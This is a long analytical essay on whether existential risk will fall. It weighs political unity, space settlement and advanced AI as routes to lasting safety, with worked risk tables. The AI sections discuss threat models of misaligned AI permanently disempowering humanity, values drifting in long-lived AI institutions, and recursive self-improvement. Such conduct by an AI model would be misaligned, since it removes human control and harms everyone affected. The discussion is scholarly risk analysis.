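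Even if a shared government would care only somewhat more about risk, it could still reduce risk a great deal, because countries often build dangerous weapons in response to their rivals, and a shared government could remove that reason altogether. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a twentyfold increase in concern lowers the hazard at any one date by a factor of little more than ten, which supports Thorstad. But it also brings forward the point at which growth starts to reduce risk, so its effect over time can be enormous. Unity might therefore determine whether humanity survives, even though it could not make the world safe by itself.

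The second virtue is patience. Some governments have set up citizens' assemblies or appointed commissioners to speak for future generations. Thorstad accepts that these can help, and notes that similar changes have drawn more attention to climate change. But he doubts that an impatient public would accept large sacrifices for people in the distant future, and expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

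The growth models offer a partial reply, because in them wealth can substitute for some patience. In the later example, halving the rate at which people discount the future leads to about the same sacrifice for safety as 23 more years of growth. If people in these models are rich enough, they will make sacrifices for safety to protect their own lives, even if they don't care about the distant future. Wealth doesn't help with unity, however, since a rich country can still leave others to pay for safety.

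Evidence about real institutions could show whether humanity is becoming wiser in the way these arguments require. The most direct measure would be the share of output that societies spend on safety as they get richer. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one dollar in every 850,000 of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the relevant figure is much higher, because it should include consumption lost to regulation and spending that also prevents smaller disasters. Such figures for many countries over several decades would test whether safety spending rises with income and whether small countries leave that spending to large ones.

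Evidence on how long patient institutions last would also help. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary reduced its commissioner to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had one since 2016. Three cases are too few to estimate a survival rate, but the first two show that later governments can abolish or weaken such posts.

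Treaties provide a harder test, because they show whether countries keep promises they could gain by breaking. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Records of near misses, such as false alarms and laboratory leaks, could show whether the people who control dangerous technology are becoming more careful. Even fifty years of steady improvement would show only that risk was falling. We could not tell from so short a record whether the risk was 1% per century or 0.01%.

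## Whether settling space would make humanity safe

Even if people can't make one planet safe, they might survive by living on several. Sagan wrote that every surviving civilisation is "obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting a city on Mars. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, uses this argument against the claim that people should leave Mars unsettled to conserve it for science. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a stronger claim in the title of his 2019 paper, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*.

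### The arithmetic of insurance

Suppose humanity has k settlements, including Earth, and each has a probability p of dying out in any century. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is p<sup>k</sup>. With p at 10%, this is 1% for two settlements and 0.1% for three.

But some disasters could reach every settlement at once. If the probability of such a common cause is c per century, the total risk is

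c + (1 − c)p<sup>k</sup>

The table assumes that p is 10% and that survivors resettle any lost world before the next century begins.

| Settlements | Risk per century, no common cause | Expected full centuries | Risk per century, common cause of 1% | Expected full centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 10.9% | 8 |
| 2 | 1% | 99 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 999 | 1.1% | 90 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | 1.0% | 99 |

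Three settlements remove most of the risk that settlements can remove, and adding more never brings the total risk below 1% per century. Even 1% is a hundred times the 0.01% per century that the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis allows.

The table also assumes that lost settlements are replaced. If they aren't, three settlements with no common cause of loss last about 17 centuries on average, instead of 999.

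Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, ask how quickly the number of copies of something must grow for it to have a chance of lasting forever. If N(t) copies exist in period t, and each has a probability µ of being lost, the chance of surviving forever is

(1 − µ<sup>N(1)</sup>) × (1 − µ<sup>N(2)</sup>) × (1 − µ<sup>N(3)</sup>) × …

The terms µ<sup>N(t)</sup> are the risks in successive periods, so their sum must be finite. Logarithmic growth in the number of copies is enough to achieve this. If N(t) = log<sub>a</sub>(t), then µ<sup>N(t)</sup> = t<sup>log<sub>a</sub>(µ)</sup>. The sum is finite if the exponent log<sub>a</sub>(µ) is below −1, which is true whenever a is between 1 and 1/µ.

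For example, suppose each settlement has a 10% risk per century and the number of settlements in century t is twice the base-10 logarithm of t, rounded up. Humanity then needs two settlements in the tenth century from now, four in the hundredth and fourteen after a billion years. The risk of losing them all falls at least as fast as 1/t<sup>2</sup>, so from the tenth century onwards humanity has at least a 90% chance of lasting forever. Half as many settlements would not be enough, because the risk would fall only as fast as 1/t.

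This result assumes that settlements fail independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call a very hard problem in practice. Some correlation does little harm. If five of ten settlements always survive or perish together, the ten protect humanity as well as six independent ones. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect common causes to matter far more than many separate accidents in the same period. The rescue system could be one such cause, for instance if it fails to detect that a copy is gone.

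Eubanks distinguishes surviving through numbers from surviving through intelligence, and thinks a civilisation has to rely on intelligence. Settling space would give humanity the protection of numbers too, but people would still need intelligence to deal with threats that could strike many settlements at once.

### Which dangers distance would stop

How much a space settlement would protect humanity depends on how much of today's risk is confined to one planet. The table uses Ord's estimates for this century and assumes a distant settlement that can survive without Earth.

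| Danger | Ord's estimate | Protection from a distant settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | Nearly complete |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Nearly complete |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Good, unless the settlement is a target |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | Good against accidents, weaker against a deliberate attack on every settlement |
| Hostile AI | 10% | Weak if the AI can send signals or spacecraft |

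*High risk, low reward* uses figures like these to argue that settling space would mainly remove natural risk, which is a tiny part of the risk pessimists fear. If settlements removed all the risk in the first three rows, Ord's estimate of one in six would fall only from 16.7% to about 16.5%.

Thorstad also doubts that settlements near the Earth would help much with the rest. He asks whether scientists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to other planets. This is a fair question about people who want to kill all of humanity and can reach space, but laboratory accidents are not deliberate, and most terrorists could not reach space. The months-long voyage to Mars would also act as a quarantine, unless the disease took even longer to cause symptoms. A settlement might therefore remove a substantial share of the risk from pandemics, though most of Ord's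 total would remain.

The political scientist Matthew Rendall thinks Thorstad dismisses space settlement too quickly. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) quotes Ord's view that some risks, such as disease, war and tyranny, are correlated between planets, and that hostile AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Rendall replies that a dangerous signal has to be received as well as sent. Some people would settle other planets to get away from the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and they might refuse all contact. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

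A commenter on Rendall's post objected that an AI trying to kill everyone would not need a recipient. Sending an automated weapon is much easier than sending a human colony, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits at the edge of the Solar System. The commenter replied that the same is true of hunting down isolated people on Earth. An AI that kills remote islanders because it wants every available resource would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto. Distance therefore adds little protection against the kind of AI that could cause extinction.

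Isolated settlements also can't resettle one another's worlds, a drawback that Rendall does not discuss. Ten isolated settlements that each face a 10% risk per century would last about 27 centuries on average. If they stay in contact and replace their losses, they last longer than that, provided the risk of a disaster that destroys them all at once is below about 3.5% per century. If that risk is 10%, as Ord estimates for AI this century, isolation is better, but 27 centuries is still far short of existential security. For isolated settlements to last much longer, their own societies would have to become very safe, which is the problem that settling space was supposed to solve.

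Settling space could be more valuable once human-made risk is very small. Suppose this risk falls to 0.001% per century while natural risk stays at 0.01%. Humanity could then expect to survive about 9,100 more centuries on one planet, or about 100,000 if settling several planets made natural risk negligible. If two perilous centuries with a 20% risk in each came first, settlement would raise the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth from about 145v to about 1,600v. Settlement would therefore increase the benefit of ending the time of perils, but something else would have to end it by reducing human-made risk.

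### How soon a settlement could survive without the Earth

A colony that needs spare parts, medicines or computer chips from Earth dies when its stocks run out, so its survival depends on people surviving on Earth. If people on Earth face a 10% risk of dying out and the colony has a 20% chance of surviving alone, the colony reduces the risk of human extinction only to 8%.

The technical evidence is discouraging. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona, to live for two years on what it produced. Oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to about 14% within sixteen months, and the operators had to pump more in. The International Space Station can now recover about 98% of its crew's water, but the crew's food still comes from Earth. Nobody has spent more than about three days on the Moon, so we don't know whether people could have and raise healthy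 children in low gravity.

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's book *A City on Mars* (2023) considers these problems together with the legal and political ones. It concludes that settlement is not a promising way to reduce near-term risk, and that Earth would be a better home than Mars even after a nuclear war or severe climate change. The Weinersmiths favor a long period of research followed by large-scale settlement, because a small early colony could not support itself.

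People planning settlements expect faster progress. In 2017 Musk wrote that a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars would need about a million people and take 40 to 100 years to build. He hoped to land cargo there in 2022, but no SpaceX ship has yet done so. In February 2026 he said the company had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which it might build in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. Building a city would not by itself create a settlement that could survive without the Earth. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (Centauri Dreams, 2025) quotes the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, who describes sealed habitats with closed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or water-rich asteroids as only the first stage of extending the biosphere.

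One commenter on Rendall's post argued that any settlement beyond the Earth would need technology at or above today's level. This is a serious problem for Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive for a long time after giving up modern technology or falling back to Neolithic conditions. People on Mars who could no longer maintain their machines would soon run out of air.

Another commenter replied that a colony need not be fully independent to be useful. It only has to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. This is much easier, since a few decades of stores and spare parts might be enough. But such a colony is a refuge, and people could also build refuges on Earth, where air and water are already available. A refuge in space has a clear advantage only when the danger would reach every shelter on Earth.

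Ćirković supports food stores, data banks and refuges on Earth, but thinks some of these would work better in space. His more general reason for settling space is that everyone on Earth depends on a single biosphere, and one system is more fragile than many. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* wrote that a widely spread population is a more durable safeguard than political institutions, which people can overthrow, or bunkers on a single planet. These advantages are real in the long run, but only if the settlements become large and independent.

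Some critics instead question whom a refuge would benefit. *We the Living*, a later defence of space settlement, quotes Konrad Szocik's question, "A refuge for whom?", and replies that humanity is a single biological species. That reply is enough if a calculation counts only whether the species survives, but it does not show that the people left behind should pay for a refuge that would do little for them.

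Settlements around other stars would be more independent, but they would come much later. Ćirković notes that people spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a disaster in another system. Thorstad answers that this protection is many millennia off, so it can't make the perilous period short. The forecasting site Metaculus gives a median date of 2248 for the launch of the first interstellar mission to settle another star, and a 25% chance that the launch comes after 2500.

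The pace of settlement matters so much because humanity has to survive until the settlements are ready. A 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 160v if settlements lowered the risk from 20% to 0.01% per century after two centuries, but only 3v if they did so after twenty. Rendall's later post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, claims only that a permanent fall in risk through space settlement is not wildly unlikely. That justifies giving the possibility some weight, but most of its value comes from scenarios in which settlement is quick and the common causes almost disappear.

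### Whether expansion adds danger

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that spreading through space could make humanity less safe. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that human annihilation could become more likely in a colonised universe. In a longer article, summarised by Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres uses Thomas Hobbes's argument that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of attack. Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would become different species with different cultures and beliefs, and that no government could keep the peace between them. Torres therefore thinks that every delay in settling space is desirable.

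Deudney also worries about the Solar System, which he compares, in a passage Rendall quotes, to the Polynesian islands "with hydrogen bombs". He expects weapons to be very powerful relative to the small areas where people live, and thinks lasers could strike across the inner Solar System as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. People who can move asteroids for mining could also use them as weapons, which was Sagan's worry about asteroid deflection.

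Rendall replies that distance makes war harder and gives people less to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, probably because they have little to do with each other. Defenders would also have time to see an attack coming, unless it travelled at the speed of light. A commenter cited an estimate that lasers work only within about one light second, less than the distance to the Moon, if the target can react. If this is right, Mars is safe from lasers on Earth, but habitats that orbit close together are not safe from each other's. Settlements might therefore become targets long before they become independent enough to provide insurance.

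Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes a different argument, which does not require a war. Stone sorts dangers by how far they can spread:

- Eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war threaten people on one planet.
- Extreme flares, exploding stars and accidents with huge structures in space threaten civilisations around one star or a few.
- Self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and vacuum decay could threaten a whole galaxy. (Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached.)

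More settlements help against the first two groups. But if anyone anywhere can start a disaster in the last group, each new settlement makes one more likely. In the insurance formula, c then grows with k. If each settlement has a probability q per century of destroying every settlement, including itself, c equals 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. The table sets p at 10% and q at 0.01%.

| Settlements | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
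|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In this example, humanity is safest with four settlements and hardly safer with a thousand than with one. If humanity settled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, even a q of one in a trillion per century would give a total risk of about 10% per century.

Stone concludes that a galactic catastrophe is almost certain eventually. This follows only if such catastrophes are possible, nobody can defend against them, and q does not fall quickly enough as civilisations learn. Stone is unsure about the first two conditions, giving a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible and a 75% chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation. One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that people could defend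 against most of the listed disasters and that the others rest on shaky physics. In another reply, a reader suggested that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light might eventually put some of humanity's descendants beyond the reach of any disaster.

Ćirković answers Torres partly with physics. To scatter the stars of the Milky Way, a weapon would have to release about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, as much as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. The destruction would also take tens of millions of years. This is a good reason to dismiss weapons that tear galaxies apart, but a self-replicating machine would not need to move any stars. It could attack one settlement at a time and use local materials to make copies of itself.

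He also thinks Torres lumps together very different kinds of expansion. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, and those between nearby stars take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Only delays of thousands of years or more would separate people in the way Torres describes, so a colony on Mars need not produce a hostile new species. This is persuasive about separation, but it does not address Deudney's concern that people in the Solar System would be close enough to attack each other.

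Ćirković's claim that our distant descendants would be peaceful is weaker. He argues that aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who no longer evolve this way would lose it. But he accepts that they could still have conflicting goals and ideologies, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks these would lead to war. Given how much a single war could destroy, it seems unreasonable to assume peace until someone proves otherwise.

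Both writers recognise that controlling the danger could itself be dangerous. Ćirković argues that Torres's reasoning would also justify repressive control of people on Earth. Stone proposes a system of government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers, with knowledge of every route to a galactic catastrophe and the power to stop anyone from taking one. Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian and probably requires superintelligent AI, and Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have solved the problem.

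Natural dangers make settlement necessary in the long run, but they are rare enough to allow such a delay. Ćirković uses a traditional estimate of one in 100 million per year for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would add a risk of about one in 100,000. Using Ord's higher estimate for all natural hazards combined, the same delay would add about 0.1%. The delay would add more risk if early settlements protected people from pandemics or nuclear war, but a ban on interstellar travel would still allow settlements within the Solar System.

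## Whether advanced AI would end the period of high risk or prolong it

Many people who expect existential risk to fall think advanced AI will reduce it. *High risk, low reward* leaves that argument out because, according to a footnote, it depends on questions about AI that are too difficult to address in a single paper. Thorstad added online that if the other arguments fail, support for the astronomical value thesis may depend largely on views about AI. AI also accounts for most of the present risk in Ord's estimates.

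An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims people intend it to have. Pessimists fear that misaligned systems able to plan and act on their own could permanently take power from humanity. Optimists hope that equally capable aligned systems would remove this danger and most others. One of Thorstad's online readers thought the pessimists' fear supports the optimists' hope, because any AI that could kill people on other planets could also, if aligned, do a great deal to protect them. But protection may be harder than destruction, because a single successful attack in any century would defeat it.

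### How AI might make humanity safe

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests the most direct route out of the period of high risk, in which a single actor capable of managing existential risks gains control of civilisation. With no rivals, this actor would have no reason to join an arms race and could stop others from building weapons. It would in effect provide the policing and world authority that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need.

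Shulman's version doesn't require a single ruler. He expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and thinks automated police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks the world will probably pass through unstable conditions until it reaches a stable one.

Stability may come too late, however. Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming permanently safe, and a 20% risk of extinction per century until it does. Humanity has only about a 31% chance of reaching safety before it dies out. To improve those odds, AI would have to bring about safety sooner or reduce the risk in the meantime.

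Advanced AI might help end the period of high risk by speeding up defensive research. If AI systems could design vaccines, find software flaws and improve the detection of new pathogens within months, people might be ready for dangers that would otherwise surprise them. This would not require a new governing power, but attackers could use the same systems unless defenders got them first.

### What a single transition is worth

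AI could make the perilous period much shorter. If existential risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.01% per century afterwards, shortening the period from ten centuries to one raises the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk from 26.9v to 200v.

Another reader of Thorstad's argument suggested that AI inherently creates a time of perils. At some point people will create an AI more capable than themselves, and it may destroy them. If it doesn't, a later AI would find it harder to do so, because the first would have a head start. This treats the danger as a transition risk, which humanity faces once.

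Surviving the transition to advanced AI might not make humanity safe, though. Suppose the transition takes place this century and carries a 10% risk of extinction. If humanity survives, it has some chance of reaching security, where the risk falls to 0.01% per century. Otherwise the risk stays at 10% per century.

| Chance that survivors reach security | Value of cutting the transition risk from 10% to 9% | Value of raising the chance of security by one percentage point |
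|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100v | Not possible |
| 50% | 50v | 90v |
| 10% | 10v | 90v |
| 1% | 1.1v | 90v |
| 0% | 0.1v | 90v |

If the chance of security is only 1%, the value of the cut in risk falls from 100v to about 1.1v, of which 0.1v comes from futures in which the danger continues. This is still about eleven times what the cut would be worth if security were impossible.

The last column shows that, in this example, making security one percentage point more likely is better than reducing transition risk by one point, unless the chance of security is already above about 90%. The comparison doesn't account for how hard each change would be to achieve, and nobody knows which is easier. But people who doubt that a successful transition would bring safety have more reason to work on what happens after it.

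The hypothesis also includes the claim that risk will fall soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050. To qualify as AGI, an AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These forecasts suggest that the transition to advanced AI will probably begin this century, but it could take much longer for the world to become anything like secure.

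### Institutions that could last for millions of years

For AI to keep risk low, its protection has to last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they don't assume that it is far more intelligent than people.

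In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run institution that already dominated the world could escape the foreign enemies, ageing leaders and disloyal officials that threatened past governments. New technology has also unsettled governments by changing people's values, but it would be unlikely to give a weak opponent enough of an advantage to overthrow such an institution.

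Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution doesn't cover questions that its writers never considered, but an AI system trained on their views could predict what they would probably have thought. The institution could also store many copies of the system. If each copy has a 1% chance of error in a given piece of data, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. Storing the copies in different places would also protect the data against local disasters such as earthquakes.

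Preserving information is easier than making systems continue to act on it. An AI that learns about the world may change its values as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgement.
- It could inform several copies in different ways and let them debate the question or vote on it.
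- It could regularly reset the systems that do routine work.
- If it still could not rule out drift, it could stop its systems from considering whatever might change their values, even if this meant halting philosophy or technological progress.

A civilisation that stopped technological progress too early could not leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and fending off enemies solid, but are less certain that people could align AI and keep it aligned. They think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, the main exception being an encounter with aliens. They are describing what is feasible, and deliberately say little about whether anyone will build such an institution.

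The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis doesn't require an institution to last a trillion years. An institution that lasts a million years on average has a 0.01% chance of failing in any century. If every failure led to extinction and nothing else did, extinction risk would also be 0.01% per century, the most that the strong version allows. Under the same assumptions, a 1% chance of failure per century would make the risk a hundred times too high.

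People might build this stability gradually. A government could first make itself likely to last a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last for centuries. AI would give it a reason to start, because wars and changes of power that once took generations might happen within a few years. Leaders who wanted only to survive and keep their positions might therefore create institutions that long outlast them.

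### Bernard's eighteen premises

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, gives the most systematic analysis of the AI argument. It divides the argument into four claims: existential risk is high and people can reduce it; aligned AI would make the risk very low and keep it low; the resulting future would be long, large and good; and that future has overwhelming moral weight. It splits these claims into eighteen premises, which the table lists with a reason to doubt each.

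| | Premise | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will be able to build affordable AI that plans and acts strategically | Technical problems or costs could prevent it |
| 2 | They will have strong incentives to deploy it | Governments might ban it or keep it to themselves |
| 3 | Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI | Language models already interpret vague instructions sensibly |
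| 4 | Some misaligned AI will be deployed and seek power | Laws or social norms might stop its release |
| 5 | Some of it will permanently disempower humanity | It might become only one powerful actor among several |
| 6 | Other risks are significant but won't destroy humanity first | Biological weapons might overtake defences |
| 7 | Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks | Wars between great powers may be very hard to prevent |
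| 8 | It can also remove the risk from misaligned AI | Nobody knows how capable it would have to be |
| 9 | It will stay aligned indefinitely | Its values might drift, or someone might corrupt it |
| 10 | No bad actor will ever control AI that obeys its developers | Terrorists or selfish rulers might obtain it |
| 11 | There are no unknown dangers that could defeat it | New technology might always bring new threats |
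| 12 | Aligned AI will produce a lot of value | People might choose not to settle space |
| 13 | Human lives will be good | Present improvements might not continue |
| 14 | Animal lives will not be too bad | Farming and suffering in the wild could spread to other planets |
| 15 | Digital minds matter and will not have bad lives | They might not be conscious, or people might exploit them |
| 16 | Humanity will not meet aliens | Nobody knows whether they exist |
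| 17 | The value of a world is the sum of the values within it | Population ethics has serious rival theories |
| 18 | Future lives deserve nearly full weight | Many economists discount them |

If all eighteen premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the argument would have a 15% chance of being true. At 80% each, the chance would be 1.8%. A footnote in the Rethink Priorities report gives 0.56% for premises at 75% and 0.00038% for premises at 50%. It also gives 0.00000015% for premises at 25%, which is about a hundred times too high. For the argument to be more likely true than false, each premise would need a probability of at least 96%.

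These calculations are easy to misuse. Bernard says that the premises are placeholders, that he doesn't defend a probability for any of them, and that the argument may not need them all. He also warns of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps. People who do this often forget to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, and overlook other ways to reach the conclusion.

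Correlation alone can greatly raise the chance that all eighteen premises are true. An AI that could prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear war could probably also stop a misaligned rival, so premises 7 and 8 are likely to be true together. With an 80% chance for each premise, the chance that all eighteen are true is 1.8% if they are independent, but 41% if they fall into four independent groups whose members are either all true or all false.

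Some premises are also unnecessary. If AI turns out to be easy to align, premises 3 to 5 are false, but by Ord's figures, the risk from everything else this century would still be about 6.7%. If aligned AI then reduced the risk to 0.01% per century, cutting that 6.7% by a tenth would be worth about 67v, because people would need to survive the other dangers until AI reduced them.

Other premises concern how good the future would be or how much weight it deserves, which affects the value of survival but not whether risk will fall. Only premises 1, 7 to 11, and 16 bear directly on whether AI would bring lasting safety. If these seven are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 48% if each is 90% likely, 21% if each is 80% likely, and 0.8% if each is 50% likely. Even requiring all seven may be too strict, because some unknown dangers might be harmless to a well-prepared civilisation,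 and some aliens might be friendly.

Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give the full argument a low credence, and that anyone who relies on it alone must accept letting probabilities below 1% drive their decisions. This is a fair judgement about the version with eighteen premises, though the probability is an estimate that hasn't been measured. Relying on the argument would be fanatical only if the probability were far smaller. At a credence of 1%, the argument still supplies most of the value in the earlier example.

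### How AI could prolong the danger

AI might create new dangers faster than it removes old ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to bring many new technologies within a few years, which in Bostrom's urn analogy would mean drawing balls much faster.

This need not increase the total danger. In the earlier example with 300 balls left, humanity has a 51% chance of surviving them all whether inventors draw them over three centuries or thirty years. But compressing the danger into one century makes action now more valuable. If risk is 0.01% per century once all the balls are drawn, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 128v when the draws are spread over three centuries, and about 488v when they all happen in this one.

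The danger does increase if institutions can't keep up. If governments had no time to regulate each invention, and this doubled the chance that it is black, humanity's chance of surviving all 300 would fall to 26%. AI might help governments work faster too, but elections, treaties and building factories would still take time.

Rival systems could also prolong the time of perils, because the first aligned AI would have to stop every dangerous system built after it. If ten misaligned systems per century would each cause extinction unless stopped, and the aligned AI stopped each with 99% probability, the risk of extinction would still be almost 10% per century. To reduce that risk to 0.01%, the aligned AI could let through no more than one such system in 100,000.

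Finnveden and colleagues would answer that a dominant institution could stop anyone from building dangerous rivals. This would lower both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. But prevention requires surveillance, and Rethink Priorities asks what freedoms people would have to give up and when that loss would become unacceptable.

An aligned AI can also be dangerous if it obeys the wrong people. A terrorist might use it to build weapons, and a ruler might use it to take a larger share of the world's wealth without making anyone else better off. Premise 10 requires that no bad actor *ever* control such a system, which is demanding over a future of millions of years. A system that refused some orders would be harder to misuse, but its developers would have to decide in advance which orders it should refuse.

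The danger could return much later if an AI's values drifted. One of Thorstad's readers doubted that an AI that spared humanity at first would keep good values for several million years, or could coordinate with AI systems in space colonies whose values might differ. Voting among copies of an AI protects against random errors, but not against an error that all the copies share. If the original system misunderstood its makers in a way that only became apparent after a thousand years, every new copy would repeat the mistake.

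Finally, the methods that would preserve a good society would also preserve a bad one. Suppose AI makes extinction almost impossible after this century, but the resulting society has a 70% chance of being good, with a value of v per century, a 20% chance of having no value overall, and a 10% chance of having a value of −v. The expected value of a future century is then 0.6v, and a cut in risk worth 100v in the earlier example is worth about 60v. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger, and suggest that a society might block all change except from a few accepted sources, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

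### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Some of the hopes and fears about AI depend on how quickly it will improve. According to the singularity hypothesis, AI systems will learn to improve themselves, each improvement will make the next one easier, and the systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow that fast.

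Intelligence would have to grow extraordinarily fast. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 extrapolation in which the world's population became infinite by 2026, whereas actual population growth slowed.

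He offers four more reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can slow the whole process. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a task without limit but can't speed up the rest, the task gets at most ten times faster.
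- Physical limits get in the way. Computer chips need energy, materials and very expensive factories, and their smallest parts are approaching the size of atoms.
- Performance rises more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a more intelligent designer will produce a proportionately more intelligent machine. He says, for example, that Alan Turing was only slightly more intelligent than an average person, but could design a computer where the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that progress will continue at the same rate through many rounds of self-improvement.

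Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the rate of improvement in AI is the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of each further improvement. He expects rapid growth if the effort is high while the difficulty stays low. One reason he thinks the difficulty could be low is that a computer copy of a human brain, once it existed, would be easy to improve. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

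If Thorstad is right, AI will improve more slowly, which makes it less likely to overpower humanity before anyone can react, but also less likely to end every other danger within a few years. However, the argument that AI could make institutions very stable doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because Finnveden and colleagues assume only AI at about human level. Slow progress might therefore delay the end of the perilous period without preventing it.

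### What progress up to late 2026 adds

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is the "time horizon" estimated by the research group METR, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%, but the increase is still more than seventyfold.

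This weakens the claim that performance always grows slowly, but it doesn't establish the singularity hypothesis. A few years of rapid growth are again local evidence, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Inputs have grown very quickly too. Tillman (2026), writing for Forethought, thinks AI progress has probably sped up because developers now let models use more computing power when they answer a question. Getting better answers by using more computation is compatible with Thorstad's view that each further gain takes more resources.

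The evidence on self-improvement has also changed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that no AI design has ever sustained open-ended self-improvement without human help, and that experiments bring modest gains that level off after one or two rounds. In September 2026, the developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

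An independent test supports a more cautious view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. So AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI, but no one has yet demonstrated autonomous improvement over many rounds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, nevertheless wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers, which says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

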